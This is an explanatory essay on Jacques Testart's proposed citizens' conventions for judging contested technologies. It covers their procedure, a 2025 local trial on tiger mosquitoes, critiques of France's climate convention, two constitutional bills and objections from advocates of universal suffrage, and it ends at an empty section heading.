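# Jacques Testart's citizens' conventions on science and technology

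## What Testart proposed and how a citizens' convention works

A citizens' convention (*convention de citoyens*) is a procedure for judging a contested technology. About fifteen people with no stake in the matter are drawn by lot. They learn about the technology from experts who disagree with one another, question witnesses they choose themselves, and write recommendations for the authorities. The French biologist Jacques Testart proposed the procedure and worked out its rules with Sciences Citoyennes, an association he co-founded in 2002 to bring scientific research under democratic control.

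Testart came to the subject as a laboratory researcher. In an interview with the French health journal Pratiques (2015), he recalled joining INRA, the national institute for agricultural research, in 1964 to speed up the selection of dairy cows. His first calves from transplanted embryos were born in 1972. France already had surplus milk, and when he complained about this, the institute's director replied that the point was productivity, not production. In 1977 Testart moved to human fertility at the Béclère hospital, where he worked on the first French birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1982. He realised that an embryo in a dish can be inspected and selected nine months before birth. His 1986 book *L'œuf transparent* warned that without limits the technique would lead straight to eugenics. In 1990 the head of Inserm, the national institute for medical research, removed him from his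 IVF laboratory. He and some gynaecologists then set up another IVF centre at the American Hospital, the last place he worked in the field. When he opened a website in 2007, he called himself a "critic of science".

Testart criticises technoscience, meaning scientific research tied to producing technology that someone can sell or deploy. He objects mostly to who sets the research agenda. He told Pratiques that industry decides what public laboratories work on and that citizens have no say.

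Testart's proposal started from a Danish model. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public advisory body, adapted the medical "consensus conference", at which doctors look for agreement on a treatment, by replacing the doctors with ordinary citizens. Testart organised a French citizens' conference on climate change in 2002, as chair of a government commission on sustainable development. The panel astonished him, and he later called what he had seen in it *humanitude*. But every organiser of such conferences used a different protocol. In *Un outil unique pour la démocratie*, Testart, Fiorini and Pasca (2018) complained that organisers had too often improvised them in haste and without strict rules.

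### The 2007 draft law

In 2005 the regional council of Île-de-France gave the association a grant to work out how citizens' conferences could fit into French law. Four researchers joined Testart: the jurist Marie-Angèle Hermitte, the constitutional lawyer Dominique Rousseau, the sociologist Michel Callon, and Florence Jacquemot, who has a doctorate in law. They spent two years analysing conferences from around the world, kept what seemed to work, and wrote a protocol that others could reproduce. All five signed the article that presented the idea in the newspaper *Libération* in November 2007.

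They chose the word "convention" because too many different events were called "citizens' conferences" and a new word could be strictly defined, according to Sciences Citoyennes' *Rapport moral pour l'année 2007* (2008). The members of parliament who filed a constitutional bill on conventions at the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 shared this concern, writing that a meeting of citizens on a matter of general interest is not, for that reason alone, a citizens' convention.

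Testart and the association have each written descriptions of the procedure. These agree on the overall structure but differ on details, some of them important.

### The request and the steering committee

Under the 2007 draft, a convention had to begin with a request from the prime minister, parliament, citizens through a petition, or the Economic and Social Council, the advisory assembly where French employers, unions and associations sit. The council would gain a new section, the "House of Citizens", to receive requests. Sciences Citoyennes' *What is a Citizens Convention?*, an adaptation for the European Union, gives that role to the European Economic and Social Committee and also lets parliamentary groups and agencies make requests. Testart, speaking for himself in Pratiques, did not tie the request to a particular institution. He wanted an identifiable sponsor with the power to act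 on the result, nine months to complete the convention, and a controversial subject narrowed to one or a few precise questions.

The main arguments about a subject must also have circulated in public before a convention takes it up, since a panel can hardly weigh a controversy that has not yet taken place. Brochu (2018) lists this condition in a table of the steps in Testart's 2015 book. The table appears in *L'humanitude au pouvoir*, an article that borrows the book's title.

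After requesting a convention, the sponsor hands over to a separate organiser. In the European version, this is an organising committee, with two thirds of its members from the House of Citizens and one third qualified outsiders. It appoints the steering committee and recruits the facilitator. Under the French draft, it also publishes position papers, which any person or organisation may submit. Brochu, a development consultant in Québec, gives a local example of the problem with combining the roles of sponsor and organiser. In 2014 the mining company Rio Tinto, whose dams affect the water level of Lake Saint-Jean, both commissioned and ran a public consultation on its own programme for stabilising the shores.

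The steering committee is the most original part of the design. About ten people with opposed views on the question must agree on what the panel will learn, and from whom. Testart would include specialists in public debate as well as in the subject. Brochu's summary of the book adds lobbies, interest groups and activists, so in the Lake Saint-Jean case Rio Tinto would sit on the committee with its critics. Testart and the association both require consensus. If a technology's promoter and its opponent both accept a training programme, neither can easily claim afterwards that it was rigged. The committee also gives people with strong interests a useful role while keeping them away from the panel.

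Requiring consensus gives each member a veto, and a member who expects to lose has a reason to use it. The association's summary of the draft contains no rule for breaking a deadlock. Agreement among ten people also guarantees balance only between the positions they hold, so much depends on who picks them.

### Choosing and protecting the panel

Testart forms the panel from about 200 names drawn at random from the electoral roll. The organisers find out who is available, independent and interested in the theme, then choose among them to make the panel as diverse as possible in sex, age, occupation, region and political leaning. The association describes a final panel of 15 people, while Brochu, following the book, gives 15 to 20.

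Sciences Citoyennes acknowledges that fifteen people are not a statistical sample and puts the minimum for a representative one at a thousand. A thousand people cannot spend several weekends studying together, so the association calls the small number "the price to pay" for participation that goes beyond consultation. A panel's majority is not a reliable forecast of the national one, since replacing two or three members could reverse it, so the case for the panel has to rest on the quality of its reasons. Panels are also partly self-selected, because Testart would not force anyone to serve. A draw from the electoral roll also leaves out foreign residents and anyone who never registered.

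Sciences Citoyennes has since proposed a larger convention as part of a campaign on research funding. Its *Rapport d’activité 2024* (2025) describes a convention of about 150 people who would look at the whole public research budget and choose priorities for 10% of it. Smaller conventions would then take up each priority, which keeps the small panel for the specific questions Testart had in mind.

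Organisers exclude anyone with an interest in the outcome from the panel. An interest can be a professional tie or involvement in an association or union active on the question, which is treated as a sign of a settled position. The rule therefore treats private lobbies and campaign groups alike, which Brochu expects to provoke strong feelings. For example, it excludes both a drug manufacturer's sales manager and a nurse who has campaigned for years about the drug's side effects, even though the nurse knows more than most potential panellists. In Testart's scheme, both can still submit a position paper, sit on the steering committee or testify.

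The remaining panellists stay anonymous until they deliver their opinion, so that lobbyists cannot approach them. Testart also forbids any unscheduled contact between the panel and the trainers or interested parties. Anonymity is harder to maintain during the public session, because the panellists question witnesses in front of an audience and cameras before writing their recommendations. At that stage, organisers can do little more than withhold the panellists' names.

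Panellists receive no pay and serve only once. Testart and colleagues present both rules as protections against the abuses of "participatory democracy" as France practises it. Brochu connects the absence of pay with altruistic motives. A person who expected to sit on the next panel would have an interest in protecting that position. However, some people can give up several unpaid weekends more easily than others, so the no-pay rule may reduce the diversity that the draw was supposed to secure.

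### Training, hearings and the written opinion

Training takes at least two weekends, several weeks apart. On the first weekend, the panel learns the established facts, presented as neutrally as possible, and hears about the role of citizens in a democracy. On the second, experts who disagree explain what is at stake. This order makes sense because someone who has only just learned what a gene marker is will struggle to follow two geneticists arguing about it. Testart wants the trainers to cover the reasons for a controversy as well as the positions in it, so that the panel can tell a dispute over evidence from one over values or money.

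Brochu compares citizens' conventions with Québec's environmental hearings, where the public has access to every document. For one mining project, Métaux BlackRock, the documents on the project alone came to nearly 3,000 pages, not counting the arguments against it. Access to that much material is mostly theoretical. In a citizens' convention, the steering committee sorts the material for the panel, which is helpful but also gives the committee real power over what panel members read.

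The panel has two ways to check that power. It can ask for more training, according to a short illustrated guide from Sciences Citoyennes (2022). It also controls the third weekend, a public session for which the panellists decide the questions and choose whom to question. They can call an awkward specialist whom the agreed programme left out. According to Brochu, they can also call members of the steering committee, who have had no contact with them until then.

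The panel's only permanent contact is a professional facilitator with no connection to the subject or the sponsor. The facilitator carries requests between the panel and the steering committee and makes sure everyone gets to speak, but takes no position on the question.

The panel then deliberates in private, with the facilitator present, and writes its opinion. Despite the Danish name, the panellists, unlike the steering committee, do not have to reach consensus, and those who disagree may write dissenting opinions. Under the 2007 draft, a crew films everything except the deliberation, and the Economic and Social Council keeps the films available to the public. Two experts named by the organising committee evaluate the procedure afterwards. The opinion goes to parliament, which would have to give reasons for departing from it. The panel dissolves, but Testart insists that its members be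 told what the authorities do next.

### CONCISE, a trial near Montpellier

In 2025 a group of researchers and members of Sciences Citoyennes tried a local, adapted version of the citizens' convention. The project, CONCISE, concerned the tiger mosquito, which can transmit dengue and chikungunya and has spread around Montpellier. With the Covid pandemic in mind, its organisers wanted to know whether residents could help prepare for a health crisis, instead of receiving instructions from above once it had begun. The small municipalities of Murviel-lès-Montpellier, Prades-le-Lez and Villeneuve-lès-Maguelone volunteered.

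*Démocratie participative au service de la gestion de crise sanitaires et environnementales* (Benoni, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Benoni, an intern on the project, spent six months with the team, attended the early sessions and the last one, and used transcripts of the rest. MSH SUD, a Montpellier research centre for the social sciences and humanities, was the organiser and provided money, logistics and advice on method. The steering committee brought together the regional health agency, the public body for mosquito control, researchers, and specialists in entomology and public health. The project's leaders appointed guarantors to oversee the procedure, and a facilitator ran the sessions.

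Two of the roles differed from Testart's scheme. The researchers launched the experiment themselves, without an official sponsor, and the three mayors agreed to consider its results. The steering committee, as Benoni lists it, consisted of health bodies and scientists, with no declared opponents of practices such as insecticide spraying. Its members had to build a programme that included plural points of view, but such a group can agree more easily than a seed company and an anti-GMO campaigner can, so CONCISE provides little evidence about whether real adversaries can reach consensus.

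Recruitment was the hardest part. The team drew names from the municipalities' electoral rolls, but the available data were limited and few people answered. It then advertised on social media, in the local press and through institutions, so the panel could no longer count as a random draw with corrections. Thirteen people accepted. After late withdrawals and an exclusion for conflict of interest, seven took part, fewer than half the number Testart calls for. Brochu had foreseen years earlier that people in a smaller territory would live closer to the issue, making it harder to find anyone without a stake in it.

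The panel met for five sessions over two and a half days. Its training had a general part, an adversarial part and a part on request. The team added another session because the panellists needed more time to finish writing. The panel had to say what public authorities should do to prevent health risks from tiger mosquitoes and to manage an epidemic, a question the mayors and the steering committee had approved. It also had to distinguish the responsibilities of the municipality, the residents, the metropolitan authority and the state.

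The panel divided its recommendations into those for before, during and after a crisis. In its *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026), Sciences Citoyennes judged the recommendations on prevention solid and those on handling an outbreak weaker. The association had not expected a section on what should follow a crisis, where the panel asked for a collective review by a national committee. It thought this a good point, though vague about the committee. The most concrete proposal was a citizens' reserve of trained residents and municipal employees who would inform neighbours, raise alerts, and act as trusted go-betweens when mosquito-control crews arrive in a street. The panel also wanted elected officials and associations to press for public funding of research on mosquito-borne disease, and asked for strict control of private research. This last request went well beyond municipal matters, and is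 the kind Testart hoped lay people would make.

One mayor said that if she could create a reserve after the municipal elections of March 2026, she would offer a panel member a place in it. All three warned that the approaching elections kept them from acting immediately on some of the recommendations. The organisers planned to return after the elections, whoever was in office, to see what had been done with the opinion.

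Benoni found that the panellists grew more involved from session to session, helped one another and came to understand the health issues better. They also found the training so dense that it overloaded them, and she suggests using teaching methods from popular education and letting citizens help decide what the training contains. Her observations come from inside the project and concern seven people, with no comparison group, so they are encouraging at most. The practical difficulties are better established, because they happened regardless of how one judges the method. Recruiting and coordinating took skills and money that a small municipality may not have. Many residents were interested but had little time, and Benoni doubts how far such procedures can mobilise people while work takes up so much of the week. The main limit she identified was that municipalities have narrow powers over public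 health and could not carry out much of what the panel recommended.

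## The climate convention and the case for a law

The French state has the powers that the municipalities around Montpellier lacked, and in 2019 President Emmanuel Macron offered to use them on behalf of a citizens' assembly. France was emerging from the Gilets jaunes protests, which had begun over fuel taxes and grown into a revolt against the political system. On 25 April Macron announced that 150 citizens drawn by lot would take up climate policy. Their task was to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from the 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised that their proposals would go "without a filter" to a referendum, to Parliament or directly into regulations.

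Testart denied that the climate convention was a citizens' convention, despite its official name, Convention citoyenne pour le climat. In *Quelques critiques de la convention citoyenne sur le climat*, Testart (2020) classed it with the hundreds of citizens' conferences of the previous thirty years. He supported the measures it proposed but objected to its procedure, and he thought a well-publicised departure from the rules could damage genuine citizens' conventions.

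The most detailed defence comes from Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*. Thierry Pech, who heads the think tank Terra Nova, co-chaired the convention's governance committee, and Clara Pisani-Ferry advised him. As they describe it, a polling firm called numbers from a list of 300,000 generated at random, then filled quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area. The members met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Including work between sessions, they gave an average of more than 500 hours each.

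The organisers divided the members by lot into five groups, on food, housing, transport, consumption, and work and production. Each group questioned its own experts and drafted proposals, which all the members voted on. Nearly 130 outside speakers from universities, companies, campaign groups, unions and government took part (Testart counts about 140 experts). Another fourteen specialists tested ideas at the members' request, and six lawyers turned the proposals into legal language. The governance committee, 17 people including two members of the convention, met every week to run the process.

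### Testart's criticisms and the organisers' reasons

Testart objected most to the governance committee. It took the place of his steering committee, but managed the programme as it went along and, in his view, picked experts by instinct. Pech and Pisani-Ferry reply that people on the committee disagreed with one another and decided almost everything by consensus, voting fewer than ten times. In that respect it was closer to a steering committee than Testart allows. But the committee's co-chairs dealt directly with the convention's members. They opened and closed the sessions, and one of them, the former climate negotiator Laurence Tubiana, presented the Paris Agreement at the first session.

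The committee's designers were mainly trying to keep the government out. Fourniau (2022), a researcher who sat on the committee, gives the background in *Gouverner une Assemblée citoyenne ?*. Earlier in 2019, Macron had held a "great national debate" in response to the protests, and the government had been too closely involved in organising it. A group of campaigners, the Gilets citoyens, then made independence from the executive one of their conditions for the new assembly. Testart's steering committee is instead meant to prevent bias in the training.

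He also complained that the members received no training before the specialists arrived, so the best informed could dominate. This is too strong, because the organisers gave everyone a document of basic facts and brought in climate scientists, and many members described the effect as a "slap". The organisers deliberately left climate sceptics out of this introduction because the government's mandate took global warming and its human causes as given. But the members did not get a complete survey of the policy disagreements before they split into groups. The organisers arranged 23 hearings between speakers with contrasting views, but only once the work was under way.

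Testart accepted the random draw but objected to keeping several members who had already declared support for particular solutions. Pech and Pisani-Ferry say the committee did not want to demand neutrality, and would not exclude lorry drivers or airline pilots because of their jobs. They acknowledge that relying on volunteers introduced a bias. In a survey by researchers at the Paris School of Economics, 45% of members rated protecting the environment ten out of ten for importance, against 25% of a national sample. The gap was much smaller on whether climate change would have extremely painful consequences (76% against 71%).

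Their remedy is to ask potential members for their views and match the assembly's mix of views to the population's. The British climate assembly did this, and 17% of its members had little or no concern about the climate. Testart would instead remove the committed people, which is easier for an obscure technology than for the climate, because people without prior commitments on the climate might be rather unusual.

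He has a better case on the plenary votes. He argued that members were voting on the reports of groups whose training they had not shared, which reproduced the fault of elections that conventions are supposed to correct. The organisers had considered taking the five subjects in turn, with everyone present, but feared that this would leave too little time for each and that decisions from the first weekend would constrain those of the last. To compensate, they reserved between a third and a half of the time for plenary work. Even so, members approved 147 of the 150 proposals by majorities of 85% or more. Pech and Pisani-Ferry concede that members may have voted yes because they trusted the colleagues who had studied the question, or because they wanted Parliament to look at it.

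Testart's example of the damage is less convincing. He suggests that uninformed voting may explain why the members rejected a 28-hour working week, the only proposal they turned down. But according to the organisers, it was also the only proposal that provoked a broad debate in the final session.

His remaining objection was that journalists, lobbyists and anyone else could approach the members, whose names were public. He wondered whether outsiders had used early news of the working-time proposal to influence the vote, but offered no evidence. Fourniau recounts a meeting in February 2019 at which Macron agreed that he could not carry out the necessary climate policies by 2030. The film-maker Cyril Dion proposed handing the choices to an assembly, and his plan was for it to deliberate in the open. An assembly can judge a controversy in private until it has finished, but it needs an audience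 if it is meant to win public consent for unpopular measures.

Testart thought the cameras had made the members cautious, so they mostly chose among measures campaigners had already proposed. He contrasted them with the panel at his own 2002 conference on climate change, whose 36 proposals included a tax on aviation fuel, a world fund for victims of natural disasters, and the transfer of nuclear research money to renewable energy. Comparing two events so far apart, one of which he organised, cannot establish that publicity was the cause. Testart also reports that the media and the authorities completely ignored the 2002 proposals, which was not true of the climate convention.

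### What happened to the proposals

The convention delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Pech and Pisani-Ferry give ten examples of government initiatives that had followed by mid-November, including a ban on heated café terraces, a requirement to replace worn-out oil boilers with cleaner systems, and a surcharge on cars weighing more than 1,800 kg. Some had only been announced by then. The government was also preparing a bill, which became the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021.

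A list of initiatives cannot show whether a measure kept its original strength. The convention's members judged the government's response far below their ambitions, according to *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à inscrire les conventions citoyennes* (Chantrel, Monier and colleagues, 2025), a bill from a group of senators. Macron's promise of "without a filter" had encouraged them to expect a lot. Strictly, it covered only how the proposals would reach the decision-makers, and Parliament remained free to reject every one of them.

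His second convention, on the end of life, began in 2022 with 184 members and a narrower subject. France has since passed a law on assisted dying. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Assembly adopted it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions, after the Senate had rejected the text three times. Among other conditions, patients must be adults with a serious, incurable illness at an advanced stage, and able to express their wishes freely. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August with three reservations about the conscience clause for health workers, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026). RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026) reports that it appeared in the official journal five days later. The government still has to issue decrees and expects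 the law to apply from early 2027.

The convention was only partly responsible for this result. Its sponsor, Macron, had made the law one of his commitments for his second term and remained in office long enough to legislate. He was less willing to do so on the climate. In both cases the outcome depended heavily on him, and Testart wants a law to end that dependence.

### Why Testart wants a law, and how strong a one

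Testart concluded in 2020 that conventions will always be at risk of distortion, manipulation or neglect without a legal basis. His two climate examples illustrate neglect and distortion. The authorities could neglect the 2002 panel because they had no duty towards it. In 2019 the organisers could write their own protocol and call it a "convention" because the law did not define the term.

Pech and Pisani-Ferry also want a law, for a similar reason: anyone who contested the climate convention's procedure had no clear rules to appeal to. But their law would set only principles, covering the sponsor's commitment, representativeness, the organisers' independence, access to varied information, and transparency. Courts could enforce these principles, and organisers could still choose their methods. The climate convention could probably have satisfied such a law, but it would fail under Testart's,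 which would fix the protocol itself.

Testart needs the stricter version because he wants to ask more of Parliament. The anti-GMO activist Hervé Le Meur (2018) pointed out in *Technosciences* that elected politicians need only discuss a panel's opinion and that the panel never has the last word. In a reply printed with this criticism, Testart said that politicians would accept obligations towards a panel only if the law defined the procedure and someone checked that each convention followed it.

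The weakest obligation is a duty to answer, which a government can easily accept because a brief, polite refusal satisfies it. The Irish government accepted one for its second citizens' assembly, promising to respond to every recommendation. The 2007 draft placed a similar duty on parliament to give reasons. The idea still has official support. Jacquot (2026), in *Grand débat, conventions, enquêtes*, reports that France's Court of Auditors wants a right of follow-up for questions referred to the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, as the advisory assembly in the 2007 draft is now called.

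Testart demands that parliament debate the convention's opinion and then hold a recorded vote, in which each member's choice is public. Parliament could still reject the opinion, but voters would know which members had voted against it.

Testart allowed himself to "dream" of a stronger future system, in which several conventions would work on the same problem at the same time and the points on which they agreed would have the force of law. Using several panels would reduce the effect of chance in selecting participants, but any bias in the training would remain if every panel followed the same programme. Testart did not say whether each convention would have its own steering committee, or how many would have to agree.

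### Two constitutional bills

The most developed legal proposal is bill no. 779, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant l'instauration de conventions citoyennes* (Davi, Balage El Mariky and colleagues, 2025). Twelve deputies filed it on 15 January 2025, after working on it with the associations Sciences Citoyennes and Démocratie Ouverte. Under the bill, the prime minister, sixty deputies, sixty senators or citizens through a petition could request a convention on any question of general interest. A later law would set the number of signatures a petition needs.

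A new commission attached to Parliament would organise the conventions. Half of its forty members would be chosen by lot from the panels of earlier conventions, and the presidents of the two chambers and of the advisory council would appoint the rest. The draw for a convention would include foreigners living legally in France, whom Testart excludes by drawing from the electoral roll.

The bill's boldest provision is to let a convention introduce legislation, a right that now belongs to the prime minister and members of parliament. Rules on public participation usually stop short of lawmaking. Fourniau notes that the Aarhus Convention of 1998, an international treaty on participation in environmental decisions, explicitly excludes bodies acting in a legislative capacity. Under bill 779, the panel's proposals would take the form of a bill, and the procedure would then run as follows:

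1. The panel files its bill in whichever chamber it prefers, and its representatives present it to the relevant committee. The chamber has six months to reach a decision.
2. The panel has two months to give its opinion on the text that the chamber has adopted. Parliament publishes this opinion.
3. The panel's representatives appear before a committee of the second chamber, which also has six months.
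4. If the chambers disagree, a joint committee looks for a compromise. Citizens from the panel hold as many seats as the deputies and senators combined. Since this committee normally has seven members from each chamber, that would mean fourteen citizens.
5. If disagreement persists, the Assembly votes on the text.

The bill goes well beyond what Testart asked for, since citizens would help to write the compromise. However, it falls short of his request by not requiring a recorded vote, and it sets no penalty for a chamber that misses its deadline.

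The bill also fits poorly with Testart's rules for the panel. Under his rules, the panel dissolves after delivering its opinion, but the bill would require it to remain available for at least fourteen months. The bill guarantees panellists anonymity until the convention ends, yet has them speak to parliamentary committees well before then. Its articles don't provide for a steering committee or adversarial training, though the introduction mentions both training and opposing arguments. A later law would have to supply these details, so the constitutional text alone would not prevent another convention like the one on climate.

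The senators' bill, no. 244 of 18 December 2025, is more cautious. The prime minister alone could request a convention. Any other request would need the support of both a tenth of the members of parliament and one per cent of registered voters. The Constitutional Council would check the request, and the Economic, Social and Environmental Council would organise the convention. Citizens could introduce a bill and present it in both committee and full session. Only the first chamber would have a deadline, again six months, and the citizens would have no seats on the joint committee.

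Bill 244 also binds conventions to the constitutional rule that stops members of parliament from proposing measures that reduce public revenue or add to public spending. After the climate convention, for example, the government announced more money for railways and home insulation. Under this rule, a panel could not have put such an increase into its own bill. Bill 779 leaves the rule applying only to members of parliament.

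Neither bill is close to adoption. In early 2026, Sciences Citoyennes reported that deputies from five parliamentary groups had signed bill 779, but that it was still not on the Assembly's agenda. Its supporters hoped for one of the slots reserved for cross-party bills, for which they needed at least ten signatures from the governing majority. They had met the president of the Assembly and the prime minister's advisers during 2025, but budget crises and threats of dissolution had drawn attention away from the bill. The Senate referred bill 244 to its law committee, and no debate or vote appears to have followed. Even if it gets a slot, a constitutional bill from members of parliament must pass both chambers in identical terms and then win a referendum.

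### The objection from universal suffrage

The former deputy André Bellon thinks a better law would not help, because he objects to the random draw itself. Bellon (2020) argues in *Pourquoi tant de haine pour le peuple ?* that choosing citizens by lot takes legitimacy away from universal suffrage. He agrees that French democracy is in a bad state, but he blames institutions that give the president too much power and leave Parliament with almost none. He wants voters to regain control of these institutions by electing a constituent assembly.

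Bellon particularly dislikes the idea of a nation in miniature. He thinks that matching an assembly to the population by age, job and region makes it statistically similar but has little to do with political representation. "Was Engels on the right and Doriot on the left?" he asks. Friedrich Engels, Marx's co-author, came from a family of factory owners, while Jacques Doriot was a metalworker who later led a fascist party. Bellon sees democracy as the right of everyone to take part, and he thinks experts who guide a small selected group can use that group to justify their own power.

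Bellon suspects that supporters of random selection are afraid of the people. One of his examples is Dominique Rousseau, who helped draft the 2007 text and had opposed citizen-initiated referendums, partly because people could use them to demand the return of the death penalty. Bellon, who voted to abolish it, calls this contempt. He points instead to the 2005 referendum, when the French argued for months about a long and technical European treaty and then rejected it. The example shows that a whole electorate can debate a difficult text, but it is harder to imagine the same effort for every contested pesticide or medical technique. France still ratified the similar Lisbon treaty in 2008, as Bellon himself complains, which also weakens his case for the vote as a safeguard.

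Defenders reply that conventions complement elections. Pech and Pisani-Ferry describe them as purely advisory, with elected representatives making the final decision. Davi and colleagues present them as a fourth link between citizens and the state, alongside elections, unions and associations. Chantrel and colleagues insist that Parliament would keep its central role. Bellon had already dismissed this answer, comparing it to the claim that security laws exist to help liberty.

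The reply is sound for a duty to answer and for Testart's recorded vote, because elected members can refuse the opinion and voters can remove them for it. It is weaker for bill 779, which would let people whom voters did not elect and cannot remove fill half of a legislative committee, although the chambers would still have to approve the committee's text. If several conventions could make law simply by agreeing, Bellon would be right that the panels were replacing the vote.

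A referendum on the panel's proposals would answer much of his objection, since every voter could then decide. The Gilets citoyens had asked for one in 2019. In British Columbia, the government promised in 2004 to put the electoral reform designed by a citizens' assembly to the voters. The reform won 57.7% in 2005, short of the 60% it needed, and in a second referendum in 2009, 60.9% voted against it. The introduction to bill 779 mentions a referendum as one possible outcome of a convention, but the bill's articles provide no way to hold one.

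## Why Testart prefers trained citizens to expert committees

A referendum would give every voter the last word on a panel's proposals. Testart doubts that a general vote is a good way to judge a technology, because few voters have had the chance to study it. He does not trust expert committees either, but for different reasons. His argument in *L'humanitude au pouvoir*, which Testart and colleagues restated in 2018, comes down to five premises:

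1. No expert can say whether an innovation is good for humanity and the planet. Researchers can estimate its effects, but whether those effects are worth having depends on values.
2. Researchers have interests too, because political and economic pressures reach them as they reach everyone else.
3. Elected officials, even honest ones, cannot keep up with technoscience, and lobbies work on them.
4. Citizens can judge an innovation under certain conditions. They must put the general interest above their own, know the real benefits, risks and alternatives, be out of reach of outside pressure, and argue with people from other walks of life.
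5. A citizens' convention meets these conditions. Polls, public debates, elections and referendums usually do not.

Testart concludes that a convention's opinion deserves more weight than a committee's, a poll's or a referendum's. In his view, the purpose of democracy is more to find the proposals most likely to serve the common good, through a process that society has agreed on, than to let everyone express an opinion.

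Testart (2018), in *La bioéthique en révision*, illustrates his distrust of polls with a survey published that year, which found that 64% of French people favoured surrogacy. But 46% would accept it only for medical reasons, such as the lack of a functioning uterus, and 18% would also allow it for gay couples. The sponsor was a forum whose organiser, a gynaecologist, openly supports surrogacy. The example is a good argument against misleading headlines but a weaker one against polls, since Testart used the survey's own figures to correct the headline.

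The first premise, that science cannot settle questions of value, is hard to dispute. But if it is true, neither experts nor anyone else has special authority over those questions. Testart's argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, particularly on citizens putting the general interest first. Excluding people with a stake removes one obstacle to this, and Testart also believes that the panellists change during the process.

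### Humanitude

Testart calls this change *humanitude*. In a passage from his book quoted by Brochu, Testart defines it as "the idea of collective emancipation" that goes beyond compassion and looks for shared solutions. It appears when a person, in communion with others, takes responsibility for proposing actions that benefit the greatest number. Elsewhere he describes it as collective intelligence combined with empathy.

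Testart told Pratiques that a working group of very different people often produces collective intelligence, but that members of a citizens' panel also look beyond their own concerns to humanity, the planet and future generations. He called this change in each person a "mutation". He thinks it comes from responsibility and requires time and meeting in person, so a rushed public debate or an online consultation cannot produce it.

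According to Brochu, Testart sees the convention as a practical answer to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. The comparison is loose because panellists know their own age, income and health, and almost everyone has something to gain or lose on a subject such as medical care.

Testart's evidence for humanitude is mainly what he saw at conferences, beginning with the one he organised in 2002. He may have seen people become more altruistic. But people who give up several weekends without pay may have been unusually public-spirited from the start, and it is easier to be generous about a question when you have no stake in it. Neither explanation would make the panel's advice worse, but both would mean that humanitude came from how the panel was selected rather than from its deliberation.

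### The case against bioethics committees

Testart's main target is the CCNE, France's national advisory committee on ethics in the life sciences and health. President François Mitterrand installed it in 1983, the year after the first French IVF birth. In the preface to the committee's *Quarante ans de bioéthique en France* (2024), CCNE president Jean-François Delfraissy recalls a time when new biomedical techniques could give people the illusion of new powers.

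Testart complains that the committee considers one small step at a time. Each exception looks reasonable because it helps a few people in a difficult situation, but it then becomes the starting point for the next. He thinks an ethics committee should instead set limits that nobody may cross, before a technique is ready. For instance, he would worry about a technique for correcting embryos' genes even if it were meant for couples who can only conceive children with a serious disease, because he expects that nobody would then prevent its use to "improve" healthy embryos.

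He also says that members with reservations about controversial techniques have gradually disappeared as the committee's membership was renewed, though he gives no figures.

The best argument for such a committee is that it lasts, so it can build up knowledge over decades, compare a new request with earlier ones, and correct itself when the evidence changes. A citizens' panel can't do this because it dissolves after one opinion. The CCNE's members also put their names to their work, and they include philosophers, lawyers and people from the main religious traditions as well as scientists. Deciding case by case is not obviously a fault either, because a limit set in advance may deny help to people whose situation nobody had foreseen.

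Testart has served on a small expert committee himself. In 2002 he wrote a report on field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops with three other appointed figures, among them Didier Sicard, then president of the CCNE. The contents page, available from Vie publique, includes a recommendation to follow up public debates and citizens' conferences, which shows that such a committee can recommend listening to citizens.

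The CCNE also accepts part of his argument. In its Opinion 129, it stated that ethics cannot be left to a few experts alone. Since 2011 the law has required it to organise a public debate before any bioethics reform (Vigné, 2019, *Synthèse générale des États généraux de la bioéthique 2018*). This debate includes conferences of citizens who reflect the diversity of society, receive training and publish recommendations. Testart objected that in 2018 the committee had given no details about how independent its group of citizens was or how it would hear opposing views. He added that politicians were waiting for the CCNE's opinion, not the citizens'.

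Those are fair objections to the procedure, but he also dislikes the committee's conclusions. He recalled its early work as "rather conservative morality", and by 2018 he found the committee far too permissive. A convention drawn from the public may well approve what he wants to forbid. He told Pratiques that public anxiety about choosing embryos had vanished in thirty years, and that people at his lectures now demanded the right to choose their child. He expects good information to change the minds of a convention's members, but he cannot know this in advance.

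### The 1998 conference on GM crops

France first asked lay citizens to judge a national technology policy in June 1998, at a citizens' conference on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in farming and food. Parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, OPECST, organised the conference under the deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut. Testart's protocol did not exist yet, and the organisers had not invited opponents of GMOs onto the steering committee. The conference is therefore a test of his premises about citizens, but not of his full procedure.

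The closest study is by Joly, Marris and Hermitte (2003), in *À la recherche d'une « démocratie technique »*. They analysed videos of the panel's training and deliberations, interviewed its facilitator, and drew on about forty interviews with people involved in the GMO debate. Marie-Angèle Hermitte had sat on the steering committee, so she was not a neutral observer. She later helped write the 2007 draft law.

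At first the panellists doubted whether they should be there. The authorities had already approved one GM maize, Bt 176, for cultivation. "Are we supposed to serve as a justification if things go wrong?" one asked. They also worried that they weren't competent. On the second weekend, when they had to write questions for the experts, the tension nearly stopped the work.

The citizens decided to make the specialists argue with one another and note what remained unsettled, rather than act as experts themselves. At the public session they heard 27 experts in a day and a half, allowing each only five minutes and keeping the rest of the time for debate. They cut short generalities, jargon and prepared speeches. Then they wrote their report in private in twenty hours, working through the night.

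Joly and colleagues found that the panel asked about matters of general concern: who needed the technique, who would be responsible for damage, and who could stand up to the companies. They attribute this largely to the panellists having no immediate interest to defend. The panellists could ask whether the technique was worth using at all, whereas negotiators usually look for a compromise between fixed positions.

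Olivier Godard, whom Joly and colleagues discuss, favoured public debate but proposed dividing it in two. Scientists would discuss the facts, and disinterested citizens would discuss whether the risks were acceptable. This would protect the debate from bad information. But the 1998 panel learned most from watching experts disagree about the facts, which Godard's arrangement would have required them to take on trust.

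### What became of the recommendations

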